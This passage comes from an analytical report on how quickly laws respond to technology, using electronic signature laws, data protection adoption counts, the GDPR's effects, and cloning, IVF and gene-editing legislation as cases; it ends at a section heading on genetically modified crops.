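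The American rate then dropped. Only two of the remaining 12 states adopted in 2002, and after 2004 only Georgia, Illinois, New York and Washington were left. A hazard rate can fall like this even if no state loses interest, because the keener states adopt early and leave the more reluctant ones in the pool. This effect can also hide a real increase in speed towards the end of any adoption curve.

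The holdouts also had laws on electronic signatures. Congress passed an act in 2000 that recognised them in interstate and international transactions, and Illinois had its own 1998 act, based on the UN text.

### Signature laws tied to one technique

Some of the earliest signature laws are no longer in force. These laws covered digital signatures, a technique in which the signer uses a secret private key to sign and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A third party called a certification authority vouches that the public key belongs to the person named.

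Utah passed the first comprehensive law on the subject in 1995, a year before the UN model law, and based it on this technique. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20* shows that the state rewrote most of the act in 1996 and repealed all of it effective 1 May 2006. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* gives two reasons for the failure. The uniform state act and the federal act were both technology-neutral in 2000, which left Utah's law out of step, and the technique never caught on in the state.

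Utah would rank among the fastest jurisdictions anywhere if a researcher measured only the time to its first statute. But the law it kept was the neutral uniform act, which it and 21 other states adopted in 2000.

Washington State's version lasted longer, though it seems to have done little. The legislature passed it in 1996, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 19.34 RCW Dispositions*, and it took effect on 1 January 1998, according to FindLaw's *The Washington Digital Signatures Act (1998)*. The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report HB 1908* (2019) confuses the two dates, stating that the act "was enacted in 1998". By January 2019 the state had no licensed certification authorities left to regulate, and lawmakers repealed the act that year by 97 votes to 0 in the House and 47 to 0 in the Senate.

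South Korea's case is different because people did use the system. Its Digital Signature Act of 1999 set up licensed authorities to issue official certificates, which Koreans needed for internet banking and government services. According to The Korea Times' *New digital certificates* (2020), the certificates required a plug-in that worked only in Microsoft's browser and that hackers often attacked. Two presidents promised to deal with the problem. In May 2020, 21 years after the certificates were launched, parliament voted to end their official status. The newspaper attributes the delay to vested interests created by a monopoly. This is close to what Askland meant by a technology becoming locked in, although here the law caused much of the lock-in.

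Korea amended its signature act rather than repealing it. The 2017 version had whole chapters on licensed authorities and authorised certificates (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2017). In the 2021 version, one of the opening articles instead promotes the use of various signing methods (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2021). A dataset that records only whether a country has a signature law would show no change in Korea between 1999 and today.

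UNCITRAL's 2007 paper names ten other countries whose laws recognised only this kind of signature, including Germany and Malaysia (both 1997) and Japan (2001). It warns that such laws may fix requirements before the technology has matured. Utah, Washington and Korea are good examples of obsolescence in Salvador's sense but, like the works he reviewed, they can't show how often early laws fail. Measuring a failure rate would require following all the early adopters.

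In the 2025 survey, 11 of 23 governments said their law required a particular technology or method. Most of them explained that their law accepts every kind of electronic signature but gives legal advantages, such as a shift in the burden of proof, to those that meet stricter requirements. UNCITRAL calls this the "two-tier" approach.

### Why one country's lag depends on another's

Political scientists call the spread of a law between jurisdictions diffusion, and usually explain it by one of four mechanisms, each of which produces a different pattern of adoption dates.

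Pressure means that a stronger state or organisation makes some benefit depend on the law, so adoption dates bunch around the negotiations. Competition means that a government adopts a law for fear of losing business to countries that already have it, so each adoption makes the next more likely. McNicholas and Crum compared two further mechanisms, learning and imitation, in personal data laws. Learning delays followers while they wait for results, then speeds them up if the results are good. Imitation involves no such wait, and governments often copy a neighbour or a country they admire.

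In all four cases, what one country does changes another country's hazard rate. In 1999, for example, the EU adopted a directive on electronic signatures that its 15 member states had to write into national law. Those 15 laws are closer to one decision than to 15, so a researcher who treats them as independent will be far too confident about the effect of any trait the countries share, such as being rich or European.

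The American states that passed the uniform act within two years had a finished text to copy and a federal incentive to use it. *Washington's Electronic Signature Act*, a law review comment, explains that the federal act overrode conflicting state laws on electronic signatures but exempted states that enacted the official version of the uniform act. Their short lag therefore reflects the template and the incentive much more than how alert each legislature was to technology.

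Trade agreements can also help spread a model law. UNCITRAL's 2025 paper cites a dataset of 465 international agreements with digital trade provisions. Forty-two of them refer to the consistency of national law with the 1996 model law, and in 28 of those the provision is binding.

By December 2025, 97 states had joined the Council of Europe's treaty, signed it or been invited to join, up from 57 in 2013. The Council estimates that 85% of all states have used the treaty as a guide or source for their own laws. It also runs training and support programmes. The number of African states that had taken part in its cybercrime activities rose from 20 in 2013 to 50 in February 2020, and Africa's hazard rate rose in the same years. The support may have contributed to this rise, but the Asian figures are a reason not to assume so. By 2020, 32 of 42 Asian states had taken part, yet only five more had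 reached the Council's standard than in 2013.

### Event history analysis and drug test data

Comparing two regions by eye can't separate the effect of outside support from everything else that differs between them. Researchers usually try to do this with event history analysis. They make a table with one row for each country in each year in which it still lacked the law. Each row records whether the country adopted the law that year, along with possible influences such as its income, its neighbours' laws or a pending treaty. A country leaves the table once it adopts. Countries that never adopt stay in until the data end, so the analysis handles these censored cases correctly.

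A common form of the model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is the baseline hazard rate in year *t*, each *x* is a possible influence and each *b* is its estimated strength. Suppose that x₁ is 1 for countries negotiating a trade agreement and 0 for others, and that the estimate for b₁ is 0.7. Since exp(0.7) is about 2, a country in negotiations would be about twice as likely to adopt in a given year as a similar country that was not. If the baseline were 3% a year, it would have a rate of about 6%.

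Michael (2016), in *International Coercion and the Diffusion of Regulatory Data Protection*, used event history analysis on a law about drug trial results, not personal data. Drug companies must submit the results of clinical trials before a regulator will approve a new medicine. Regulatory data protection, which Palmedo (2021) calls data exclusivity, stops makers of generic drugs from relying on those results to get their own versions approved, which delays cheaper competitors. Before 1990 only 14 countries had such a law, all of them highly developed, and 60 more have adopted one since.

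Many of the new adopters have no drug industry to protect, so they get higher prices and little in return, which makes their decision to adopt puzzling. Michael found that countries became more likely to adopt if they signed a trade agreement with the United States or applied to join the EU, even after he controlled for a number of political and economic differences. He found no support for explanations based on learning, mimicry or the influence of international organisations.

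This result alone would not prove pressure, because a government that wants foreign investment might seek a trade agreement and strengthen its intellectual property law for the same reason. Michael's second body of evidence makes that explanation less plausible. According to leaked American diplomatic cables, countries in trade negotiations opposed the rule and later gave in. Countries joining the EU tried to delay it as long as they could, and on average adopted it four years before becoming members.

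His negative finding on learning and mimicry is harder to assess. Researchers can date a treaty's signing but not the moment officials learned something, so they have to use rough substitutes such as the number of neighbouring countries with the law. A poorly measured influence will tend to look weak even if it is real. His thesis, *"To Promote the Progress"?*, also covers laws on traditional knowledge and on exceptions to copyright. It does find some superficial learning and imitation, mostly by governments trying to offset the rules they had been forced to accept, but little sign of competition.

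Morin and Gold (2014) also studied transplanted intellectual property rules and reached a less stark conclusion. They argue that coercion tends to start the process and then fades, while agreements between states, the socialisation of officials and regulatory competition largely take over. Both accounts could be right about different years, which a single estimate for the whole period could miss. A model that let the effect of pressure change over time would be a fairer test.

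The drug data case is a problem for measuring how fast law adapts, because the date of adoption had little to do with new technology in the adopting country. Two countries with the same medicines and hospitals and no drug industry could have adopted the rule fifteen years apart because one negotiated with the United States first. Even if measured to the day, their lags would not show how quickly either legislature responds to technology.

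## Data protection: fifty years of adoption dates, and what a count leaves out

Data protection law governs how governments and companies collect, store, use and share information about identifiable people. Its adoption dates are more complete than those for cybercrime law, where the Council of Europe's first count already included 70 states with legislation. Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973, and 172 countries had one by March 2025, according to *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf, 2025). Graham Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar who has tracked these laws for years, lists the year each country passed its first. He calculates that an average of 3.3 countries a year have adopted their first law since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020.

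### The curve, decade by decade

*2020 ends a decade of 62 new data privacy laws* (Greenleaf and Cottier, 2020) gives totals for each decade to 2019. The last row of the table subtracts their total from the one for March 2025. The hazard rates assume a pool of 240 jurisdictions. *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* (Simpson) reports that the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) examines that many for its directory. A smaller pool would raise every rate but not change their order.

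| Period | New countries | New countries a year | Total at the end | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.4% |
| 1980s | 10 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 1990s | 20 | 2.0 | 40 | 1.0% |
| 2000s | 40 | 4.0 | 80 | 2.2% |
| 2010s | 62 | 6.2 | 142 | 4.9% |
| 2020 to March 2025 | 30 | 5.8 | 172 | 7.0% |

The average number of countries adopting their first data protection law each year doubled in the 1990s and again in the 2000s, then rose by about half in the 2010s. It has since fallen slightly. Greenleaf's statement that the rate has "risen to 5.4" is correct compared with the 52-year average but not with the 2010s. His 5.4 is lower than the table's 5.8, probably because he has since found some older laws and moved them to earlier years. The hazard rate kept rising because only 98 jurisdictions still had no law at the end of 2019.

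### Why another count is lower by 28

The IAPP, a membership body for privacy professionals, counted far fewer countries at almost the same time. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey reported its total of 144 in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) dates that total to January 2025. Three differences in definition probably explain most of the gap.

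Greenleaf counts laws from enactment, while the IAPP's headline refers to laws in effect. A law can take years to move from one to the other. Greenleaf's *Global Tables of Data Privacy Laws and Bills* (2015) lists a 2003 Seychelles law that was still not in force in January 2015. Enactment is also open to interpretation. In a 2025 post, Greenleaf called the Gambia the 173rd country to enact a law after its parliament passed a bill that September, although the president had not yet signed it.

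The unit being counted also differs. Greenleaf counts separate legal jurisdictions as countries, as he explains in *Sheherezade and the 101 Data Privacy Laws* (2013). Thirteen of the 109 entries in his 2015 tables are territories or special zones, including Jersey, Greenland, Hong Kong and the Dubai International Financial Centre.

The count also depends on which laws are considered comprehensive. Greenleaf bases his test largely on the privacy guidelines of the OECD and the Council of Europe's Convention 108, a 1981 data protection treaty. In 2015 he included six laws that covered only the public sector and five that covered only the private sector. His list includes the United States because of its Privacy Act of 1974, which binds federal agencies, but Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey name the United States as the most populous country with no comprehensive national law.

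Simpson's later update of the IAPP directory finds data protection frameworks in 179 jurisdictions, 35 more than before. New laws cannot explain most of the increase, since Greenleaf found only twelve new countries with such laws in 2023 and 2024 combined. The IAPP had switched from counting countries to counting jurisdictions. Both totals cover about 80% of the world's population, so most of the added jurisdictions must have small populations.

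The French regulator's count is lower again. Saliou (2021), in *1970-2021*, counted only national laws that apply to all sectors and found 56 in 2009 and 106 in 2020. Greenleaf's figures for about the same dates are 80 and 145. The totals differ widely, but the growth rates are similar, at 89% in Saliou's count and 81% in Greenleaf's. A researcher can therefore use either count to measure speed, as long as the start and end figures come from the same one.

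### Four triggers for the same laws

Greenleaf's dates make lags easy to calculate. The table uses his enactment years, except for Brazil, which legislated in 2018. It counts from four possible triggers:

- 1965, when IBM began delivering its System/360 mainframe computers, which stands here for the arrival of large databases
- 1993, when the laboratory that created the web gave the software away
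- 1995, when the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive
- 2016, when the EU adopted the GDPR, which replaced the Directive and has applied since 2018

| Jurisdiction | First law | From mainframes | From the web | From the Directive | From the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1973 | 8 | −20 | −22 | −43 |
| France | 1978 | 13 | −15 | −17 | −38 |
| United Kingdom | 1984 | 19 | −9 | −11 | −32 |
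| South Korea | 1994 | 29 | 1 | −1 | −22 |
| Japan | 2003 | 38 | 10 | 8 | −13 |
| South Africa | 2013 | 48 | 20 | 18 | −3 |
| Brazil | 2018 | 53 | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| Median (120th of 240) | 2016 | 51 | 23 | 21 | 0 |

The median comes from Greenleaf's *Global Data Privacy Laws 2019* (2019), which gives a total of 120 countries with data privacy laws at the start of 2017. Half the world's jurisdictions took about fifty years to legislate if the lag is measured from the mainframe, or about twenty if it is measured from the web. Measuring from the GDPR would give no lag at all, which is meaningless because most of these jurisdictions had legislated before the GDPR was drafted.

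Saliou's history helps to match laws to their triggers. In the 1970s and 1980s legislators worried mainly about government files, partly because the authorities had used national registers for deportations during the Second World War. From the 1990s their main concern was private databases and the internet, and in recent years it has been the transfer of data between countries. Saliou describes South Korea's 1994 law as covering information held by public agencies, so it is fairer to measure its lag from mainframes (29 years) than from the web (at most a year).

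India's lag also depends on which end date is used. Greenleaf's tables date its first rules to 2011, for the private sector only. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act followed in 2023 and its detailed rules in 2025, and those rules take effect in stages until May 2027. Counted from the web, the lag could be anywhere from 18 to 34 years.

### Answering a technology or a trading partner

EU law restricts exports of personal data to countries whose protection the European Commission has not found "adequate", although companies can also use approved contracts. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for how the size of the EU's market leads companies and governments elsewhere to follow its rules. Critics see this as compulsion, and *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, calls it "regulatory imperialism".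 If the Brussels effect explains why late adopters legislated, we can learn little from their lags about how they respond to computers.

Some dates support this explanation. Thirteen countries joined the EU between 2004 and 2013. Four had data protection laws by 1992, and the other nine passed theirs between 1996 and 2003, after the Directive and before they joined. Existing members also put pressure on each other. In 1989 the French regulator refused to let Fiat's French subsidiary send personal data to its parent company, because Italy had no equivalent protection. Italy passed a data protection law in 1996.

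The content of recent laws also supports this. In *Now 157 Countries* (2022), Greenleaf judged that the GDPR had substantially influenced most of the twelve laws passed in the year to March 2022. In *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it* (2023), Swift counted more than 40 countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America that passed new laws in the GDPR's first five years. That figure probably includes countries that replaced an older law, because Greenleaf's worldwide total grew by only 42 over a longer period.

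The dates fit the Brussels effect less well outside Europe's immediate neighbourhood. Greenleaf's 2015 tables list about sixty jurisdictions outside the EU and its associated states that had passed data protection laws since the Directive. The Commission had found only four of them adequate: Andorra, Argentina, the Faroe Islands and Uruguay. Nine more, all in Europe, had little need for a finding because they had joined Convention 108 and its protocol. The rest may have legislated in the hope of a finding, which can take years. Brazil received its adequacy decision in 2026, eight years after it passed its law.

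Adoption also did not jump when the GDPR arrived. Forty countries passed laws in the seven years before 2017 (5.7 a year), and 52 did in the eight years after (6.3 a year). The hazard rate rose from 4.1% to 6.9%, but it had already nearly doubled from the 2000s, so the rise may just continue an older trend.

Some governments had domestic reasons. Australia passed its Privacy Act in 1988 after mass protests against a proposed national identity card. Argentina's 2000 law implemented a 1994 constitutional amendment. Tunisia, then a police state, passed its law in 2004 as part of an effort to improve its image before hosting a UN summit on the information society. The law was early for Africa, but Saliou finds it had little to do with technology or protecting Tunisians.

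Case studies suggest a mixture of EU influence and other causes. *The diffusion of data privacy laws in Southeast Asia* (2024) argues that growing digitalisation at home mattered as well as the Brussels effect. Zhang (2025), in *The EU's Digital Footprint*, compared Japanese and Singaporean law with features first found in European instruments. She concludes that EU influence grew stronger in Japan over three decades, mainly through continued contact between officials, but stayed weak in Singapore, where competition for business mattered more. Schwartz (2019) found that the EU negotiated with its partners and applied the adequacy test flexibly, though he agrees that the test gave it considerable leverage.

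Copying was also less direct than the phrase suggests. McNicholas and Crum found that countries' laws resemble those of their regional neighbours more than they resemble the Directive or the GDPR. *From fragmentation to interoperability*, a comparison of four Southeast Asian countries, describes "selective transplantation", in which governments adopt the GDPR's main principles but keep local priorities, such as Vietnam's emphasis on security.

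The evidence that the EU shaped what these laws contain is stronger than the evidence that it determined when countries passed them. A government that wants a law because its citizens have moved online will tend to use the best-known template. Separating that motive from EU influence would take an event history analysis like Michael's study of drug trial data, with internet use and exports to the EU recorded for every country and year. If internet use predicted adoption among countries with similar exports to the EU, the lags would measure at least some responsiveness to technology.

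### Six features of 71 laws

An adoption date doesn't show whether a law is weak or demanding. Nieuwesteeg tried to measure such differences in *Quantifying Key Characteristics of 71 Data Protection Laws* by coding six features from a handbook that the law firm DLA Piper publishes for its clients. His sample has only 63 laws because he lists eight of the 71 jurisdictions as having none.

| Feature | Jurisdictions out of 71 |
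|---|---|
| Consent required before collecting data | 55 |
| Duty to inform people, but no consent required | 10 |
| A data protection authority | 58 |
| Duty to report data breaches | 21 |
| Duty on organisations to appoint a data protection officer | 17 |
| Criminal penalties | 38 |
| Maximum fine above €1 million | 5 |

The five jurisdictions with large fines were Australia, Jersey, Mexico, Singapore and Taiwan. Ten jurisdictions had no fines, and 13 had a maximum below €10,000. Nieuwesteeg suspects that the threat of a fine deterred few companies, especially since regulators were unlikely to catch them. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) likewise says that few companies complied with the Directive because its fines were so low.

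He combined the features into one score using principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding features that tend to occur together. It produced two groups, the "basic characteristics" (consent rules, an authority and fines) and the "add-ons" (breach reporting, data protection officers and criminal penalties). The index is the sum of the two.

Mexico came first, followed by South Korea, Taiwan and the Philippines. Germany was the highest-placed EU member, in fifth. Mauritius ranked sixth even though its maximum fine was below €10,000, while Australia scored below average despite having one of the largest fines in the sample. The method gives more weight to features that vary together across countries, and these may not be the features that protect people best. The separate scores are a better guide to how strict the laws were than the ranking is.

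The coding also has some odd entries. Nieuwesteeg lists Thailand as having a data protection authority but no data protection law. Greenleaf dates Thailand's first law to 1997, because he counts an act on official information that covers only the public sector. The two lists would produce lags for Thailand that differ by decades.

### When almost everyone has a law

The GDPR raised the maximum fine for serious violations to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher (*OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026). Nieuwesteeg's sample includes 24 countries that were EU members in 2018, and none had a maximum above €1 million. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, all 24 moved into his top category for fines, which would have raised the number of countries in it from five to 29. Greenleaf's count didn't change, because all 24 already had data protection laws.

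Adoption is nearing its limit. By 2023 only 18% of UN member states had neither a data protection law nor a bill for one, according to Greenleaf's figures, reported in MLex's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows* (2023). In 2013 Greenleaf correctly predicted that most countries would have such laws within a decade. His and Cottier's projection of more than 200 countries by the end of the 2020s seems less likely to hold, because it extends the old trend even though fewer countries are left to adopt a law. If the remaining 68 jurisdictions adopt at the current rate of 7% a year, the total will be about 191 by then.

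In *Global data privacy laws 2025* (2025), Greenleaf concluded for the first time that revisions of existing laws had become more important than new laws. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's list for the second half of 2024 includes examples of such revisions. Malaysia began requiring companies to report breaches within 72 hours and to appoint data protection officers, and Peru adopted a 48-hour limit for reporting breaches. Nieuwesteeg had scored both countries 0 for breach reporting, so their scores would change in a new edition of his index. An adoption count would still date Malaysia's law to 2010 and Peru's to 2011.

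Revision is harder to count than adoption because it requires deciding which amendments are significant and when a replacement counts as a new law. The IAPP lists Moldova among the new laws of 2024, although Greenleaf dates the country's first to 2007. One simple measure of revision is the age of the current text. Greenleaf's 2015 tables give the years of each law's first enactment and last significant amendment, and Israel's 1981 law had gone 34 years without one. An old text might still work well, though, so age only helps identify which laws to examine.

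A better approach is to draw a separate adoption curve for each new duty. The first American breach notification law, California's, took effect in 2003, and by about 2015, 47 of the 50 states had one. In Nieuwesteeg's international sample, the figure was 21 of 71. Each new duty starts a new curve from zero, so this approach can still show differences in speed after nearly every country has a general law.

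A national count also misses changes within federations. The United States has been on Greenleaf's list since 1974, but 19 states now have comprehensive privacy laws, all passed since California's in 2018, according to National Law Review's *New State Privacy Laws Expand Consumer Data Control in 2026* (2026).

### Did stronger laws reduce harm?

Most recent studies of this question examine the GDPR, which brought a stricter law to countries that already had one. They provide little evidence about the effect of passing a first law, the event that an adoption date records.

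The GDPR has probably reduced online tracking. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking (2024)* compared websites that the GDPR covers with websites it doesn't, before and after it took effect. The covered sites ended up with an average of 22.8 trackers each, compared with 26.7 if they had followed the trend of the other sites, an estimated reduction of about 15%.

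Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, visited 525 globally popular websites from each of ten countries and found 50.5% fewer connections to trackers from the two EU countries, Germany and Spain, than from the other eight. This gap is much larger, but it comes from comparing countries at one time, so it reflects everything that differs between them. European law mostly protected people in Europe, though 28% of the sites showed cookie banners in all ten countries, which the researchers call a "moderate Brussels effect". Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa also require consent for tracking, but the researchers rate enforcement there as low, and they think strong enforcement is the key to more privacy.

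Trackers intrude on people's privacy, and criminals who steal their data also cost them money. Frailey (2024), in *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data*, followed packages of stolen data traded online between 2017 and 2023. The number of packages from countries under the GDPR fell by about 60% relative to other countries. The number of personal records on sale did not fall measurably, because packages grew by nearly 70% in the long run. He attributes these changes to hackers concentrating on large targets because the law made small ones less worth attacking. A person is not obviously better off having their details stolen in a large file than in a small one.

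Companies seem to suffer fewer breaches under the GDPR. *Regulating data* (Motoki and Pinto, 2025) compares American firms that the GDPR affected with firms that it did not. The University of East Anglia's summary of the paper reports a drop equivalent to ten breaches a year, but also sales growth 5.8 to 6.6 percentage points slower. The French regulator, CNIL (2025), estimates that the duty to tell people about breaches has prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in losses from identity theft across the EU, with 82% of the benefit going to companies. CNIL has an obvious interest in the result, and the wide range suggests that the estimate is uncertain.

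The most accessible figure, the number of breaches companies report, is a poor measure of harm. Reports to EU authorities rose 22% in 2025, to more than 400 a day, and Bloomberg Law's *Companies' Reporting of Cyber Incidents in EU Jumped in 2025* (2026) attributes part of the rise to new disclosure laws. A country will therefore look more dangerous just after it adopts a breach notification law.

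Compliance may matter more than adoption dates. Researchers at Dakota State University reviewed 35 years of privacy law and found that rights had grown stronger but were still only weakly linked to reduced harm, according to Help Net Security's *What 35 years of privacy law say*. They report that about 28% of the organisations covered by the GDPR comply with it, and about 11% of those covered by California's law do.

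## Biotechnology: fast bans, slow rules and strictness scores without dates

Greenleaf's list gives the year of each country's first data protection law, but not how demanding the law is. Most comparisons of biotechnology laws instead score how strict the rules were on one date, without recording when each rule began. Anyone comparing speeds has to collect those dates from legal surveys and statute books.

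### Cloning after Dolly

In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult animal. Their technique, somatic cell nuclear transfer, replaces the nucleus of an egg with that of an ordinary body cell. A human embryo made this way could in principle be implanted in a womb (reproductive cloning) or used as a source of stem cells in a laboratory (research cloning). Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning, but governments disagreed sharply about research cloning.

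American politicians reacted quickly. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning in March 1997, according to a timeline by the Center for Public Integrity. *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a report from The New Atlantis, a journal that wants cloning banned, dates the first bill in Congress to the same month, days after the news broke. The bill proposed a fine of up to $5,000. Members of Congress were still introducing bills in 2013, and none had become law.

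Members of the US Congress agreed on banning cloning to produce babies but disagreed about cloning for research, and each side preferred no law to the other's. In 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to ban both kinds of cloning, and it passed the same ban again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected a ban on reproductive cloning alone by 213 to 204. The Food and Drug Administration had announced in 1998 that existing law required its permission for any attempt to clone a person, and that it would refuse. If the agency was right, federal law covered reproductive cloning throughout these debates.

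The states moved faster, though Dolly was not the only trigger. In the winter of 1997–98, the physicist Richard Seed declared that he would clone people for childless couples. Kaeser's *Nationwide Human Cloning Ban Stymied as Impact Beyond Stated Goal Is Debated* reports that legislators in 22 states proposed 40 bills between January and March 1998. Those bills came about a year after Dolly but only weeks after Seed's declaration. The Center for Public Integrity names Michigan, in June 1998, as the first state to ban human cloning, but California had passed a temporary ban in 1997.

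### Laws older than the sheep

Several European countries already had laws on embryos that might apply. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) surveys 30 countries and discusses earlier statutes in Britain (1990), Sweden (1991), Germany, Austria and Spain. The lag is negative for each of these countries whose old text covers the new technique.

British courts disagreed over whether the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 covered cloning. The Act banned replacing the nucleus of an embryo, but the technique used to create Dolly the sheep replaces the nucleus of an egg. It also defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and cloning involves no fertilisation. In November 2001 the High Court held that cloned embryos fell outside the Act, and Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held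 that the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos all along. Measured from Dolly's announcement in February 1997, Britain's lag is minus six years if the 1990 Act counts as the legal response, nearly five years if the 2001 ban does, and six years if the 2003 ruling does.

A recent law may fit new technology no better than an old one. Finland passed its Medical Research Act in 1999, two years after the cloning of Dolly the sheep was announced, but still defined an embryo as the result of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. Canada's 2004 Act defines a human clone by its genetic make-up, whatever technique produced it. Most national bans are narrower. They refer to nuclear transfer and so miss newer methods, according to Langlois (2017), *The global governance of human cloning*.

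Published dates also need checking. Pattinson and Caulfield cite Spain's Law 35 as an example of legislation from before Dolly, but print its date as November 1998 instead of November 1988. Copying the printed year would change the lag from minus eight years to plus 21 months.

Of the 30 countries surveyed, 23 had national legislation on cloning. Every country had either banned reproductive cloning or left it unmentioned. Research cloning was not allowed in 17 countries and possibly lawful in the other 13, but only Belgium and Britain had deliberately passed laws to allow it. Some of the bans were temporary, such as Israel's five-year ban from 1999.

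International bodies responded quickly to cloning, but binding law took effect slowly across countries. UNESCO adopted a declaration against reproductive cloning in November 1997, and the Council of Europe opened a binding protocol for signature in January 1998, eleven months after the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep. By 2017, only 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified the protocol.

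At the United Nations, France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. Spain, the United States and later Costa Rica wanted to ban research cloning too. Some governments feared that a treaty banning only reproductive cloning would implicitly endorse research cloning, while those that wanted the research could not sign a broader ban. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter for two years, which the General Assembly then cut to one. In March 2005 the Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity, which lets each government decide how much that covers. UNESCO tried for a binding convention from 2008 but dropped the question in 2011. Delegates were more open to a ban in 2015, but Langlois found no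 practical progress after that.

### From the first IVF baby to the first statutes

Louise Brown, the first person conceived by IVF, was born in England in 1978. The Australian state of Victoria passed what lawyers usually call the first IVF statute in 1984. Norway followed in 1987, according to a table of laws on donor anonymity in *The Pandora's box of transparency opened by direct-to-consumer genetic testing*, and Britain in 1990. *The Evolution of Legislation in the Field of Medically Assisted Reproduction* (Busardò, Gulino and colleagues, 2014) reviews the EU countries and gives 1992 for Austria, 1994 for France, 1997 for Denmark and Estonia, 2006 for Finland, 2007 for Belgium and no law yet for Cyprus. It was meant to describe current law, so some of these years may be those of replacement laws. Croatia's 2012 act, for example, replaced one from 2009.

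Compans (2024), in *Alignment, Anticipation, Adaptation, or Lagging Behind?*, counts Britain, Austria and France among the countries that legislated promptly. "Promptly" here can mean 12 to 16 years after the world's first IVF birth, or somewhat less counting from each country's own first IVF baby.

The content of the statutes helps explain the wait. A ban on reproductive cloning can be written in one sentence, but Belgium's 2007 law had to settle several questions on which people can disagree separately. These included up to what age doctors may collect a woman's eggs (45) or implant an embryo (47), how long clinics may store embryos, who decides their fate if the couple divorce, and when doctors may implant an embryo after one parent's death (only between six months and two years later).

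Doctors also had rules before they had statutes. Irish clinics have offered IVF since 1987, but parliament passed its first comprehensive act only in 2024. Until then, the constitution protected the unborn, and the Medical Council, which could strike doctors off, treated creating embryos for experiments as professional misconduct. The 37-year lag between first use in Ireland and the statute therefore exaggerates how long Irish doctors worked without rules.

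### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. A court jailed him in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, which was already a crime. In December 2020 China's legislature passed a law making it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, and the law took effect on 1 March 2021.

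A conviction under old law came 13 months after the announcement. The new offence was enacted after 25 months and took effect after 27. But the same provision also names cloned embryos, and measured from Dolly the sheep, its lag is 24 years. A coder who gives each provision one trigger would make China look either quick or very slow, when its legislators had reacted to one scandal and covered cloning in the same provision.

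Other countries had acted before the scandal. Israel's 1999 cloning law also barred the creation of a person from permanently modified reproductive cells. Bulgaria's 2004 health act forbids changes to the genome that would pass to children, and Finland's 2006 act forbids implanting genetically manipulated embryos. Counted from 2018, their lags are minus 19, minus 14 and minus 12 years. Legislators were already writing laws on cloning, health or fertility treatment, and adding a clause about something nobody could yet do safely probably took little extra effort.

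### Strictness scores for embryo laws

Several researchers have coded embryo research laws across countries, but mostly for a single date. *Live and let…?* (Fink, 2005) set out to measure and explain how strict these laws were in 21 countries. Rice University's *Global collaboration needed to regulate embryo and embryoid research* describes a comparison by two Baker Institute researchers of 22 countries that invest heavily in research. Twelve had a 14-day limit on growing embryos in the laboratory, one had a seven-day limit, five had looser restrictions and four had no laws or guidelines. In *Research with embryos*, campaigners at Freedom of Research class each kind of research as prohibited, restricted or permitted.

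A survey of laws at a single date can mislead even about their content. Australia banned all human cloning in 2002 and loosened the ban in 2006, according to The New Atlantis' *Overview of International Human Embryonic Stem Cell Laws*. A 2005 survey would list Australia among the strictest countries, a 2008 survey would not, and neither would show that its parliament had acted twice in four years.

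The best exception is the International Reproduction Policy Database, introduced in *Conceptualizing and measuring state regulation of reproductive processes* (Zagel, Khan and colleagues, 2025). It codes rules on assisted reproduction, abortion, contraception, pregnancy care and sex education in 33 countries for every year from 1980 to 2020. Because it starts two years after Louise Brown's birth, it should capture nearly every first statute on IVF. Researchers can still use it as a snapshot of a single year. *Reproductive Equity Support* (Tamakoshi and Zagel, 2025) compared 30 countries on their 2020 rules.

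Compans drew on the database, among other sources, for the closest thing in this field to a test of responsiveness. She compared the age limits that 27 rich countries set for publicly funded IVF with the rate of births to women of 40 and over, year by year. She called a limit strict at 42 or below, and a birth rate high above 0.8 children a year per 100 women in that age group. Comparing the two at the time of each rule gave her four verdicts:

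- Aligned rules matched the birth rate, such as a generous limit where late births were common (Finland, Greece, Iceland).
- Anticipating rules were generous before late births rose, as in Hungary and Russia.
- Adapting rules changed as late births rose, as in Estonia, Malta and South Korea.
- Lagging rules stayed strict while late births were common, as in Germany, Spain and Japan.

"Lagging" is a doubtful description of Denmark, Spain, Portugal and Japan, which introduced their strict limits when late births were already common. Compans suggests they wanted to contain costs, in which case they had noticed the trend and decided not to pay for it. She also says her method cannot show whether births changed the law or the reverse.

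### An index of rules on genetically modified crops

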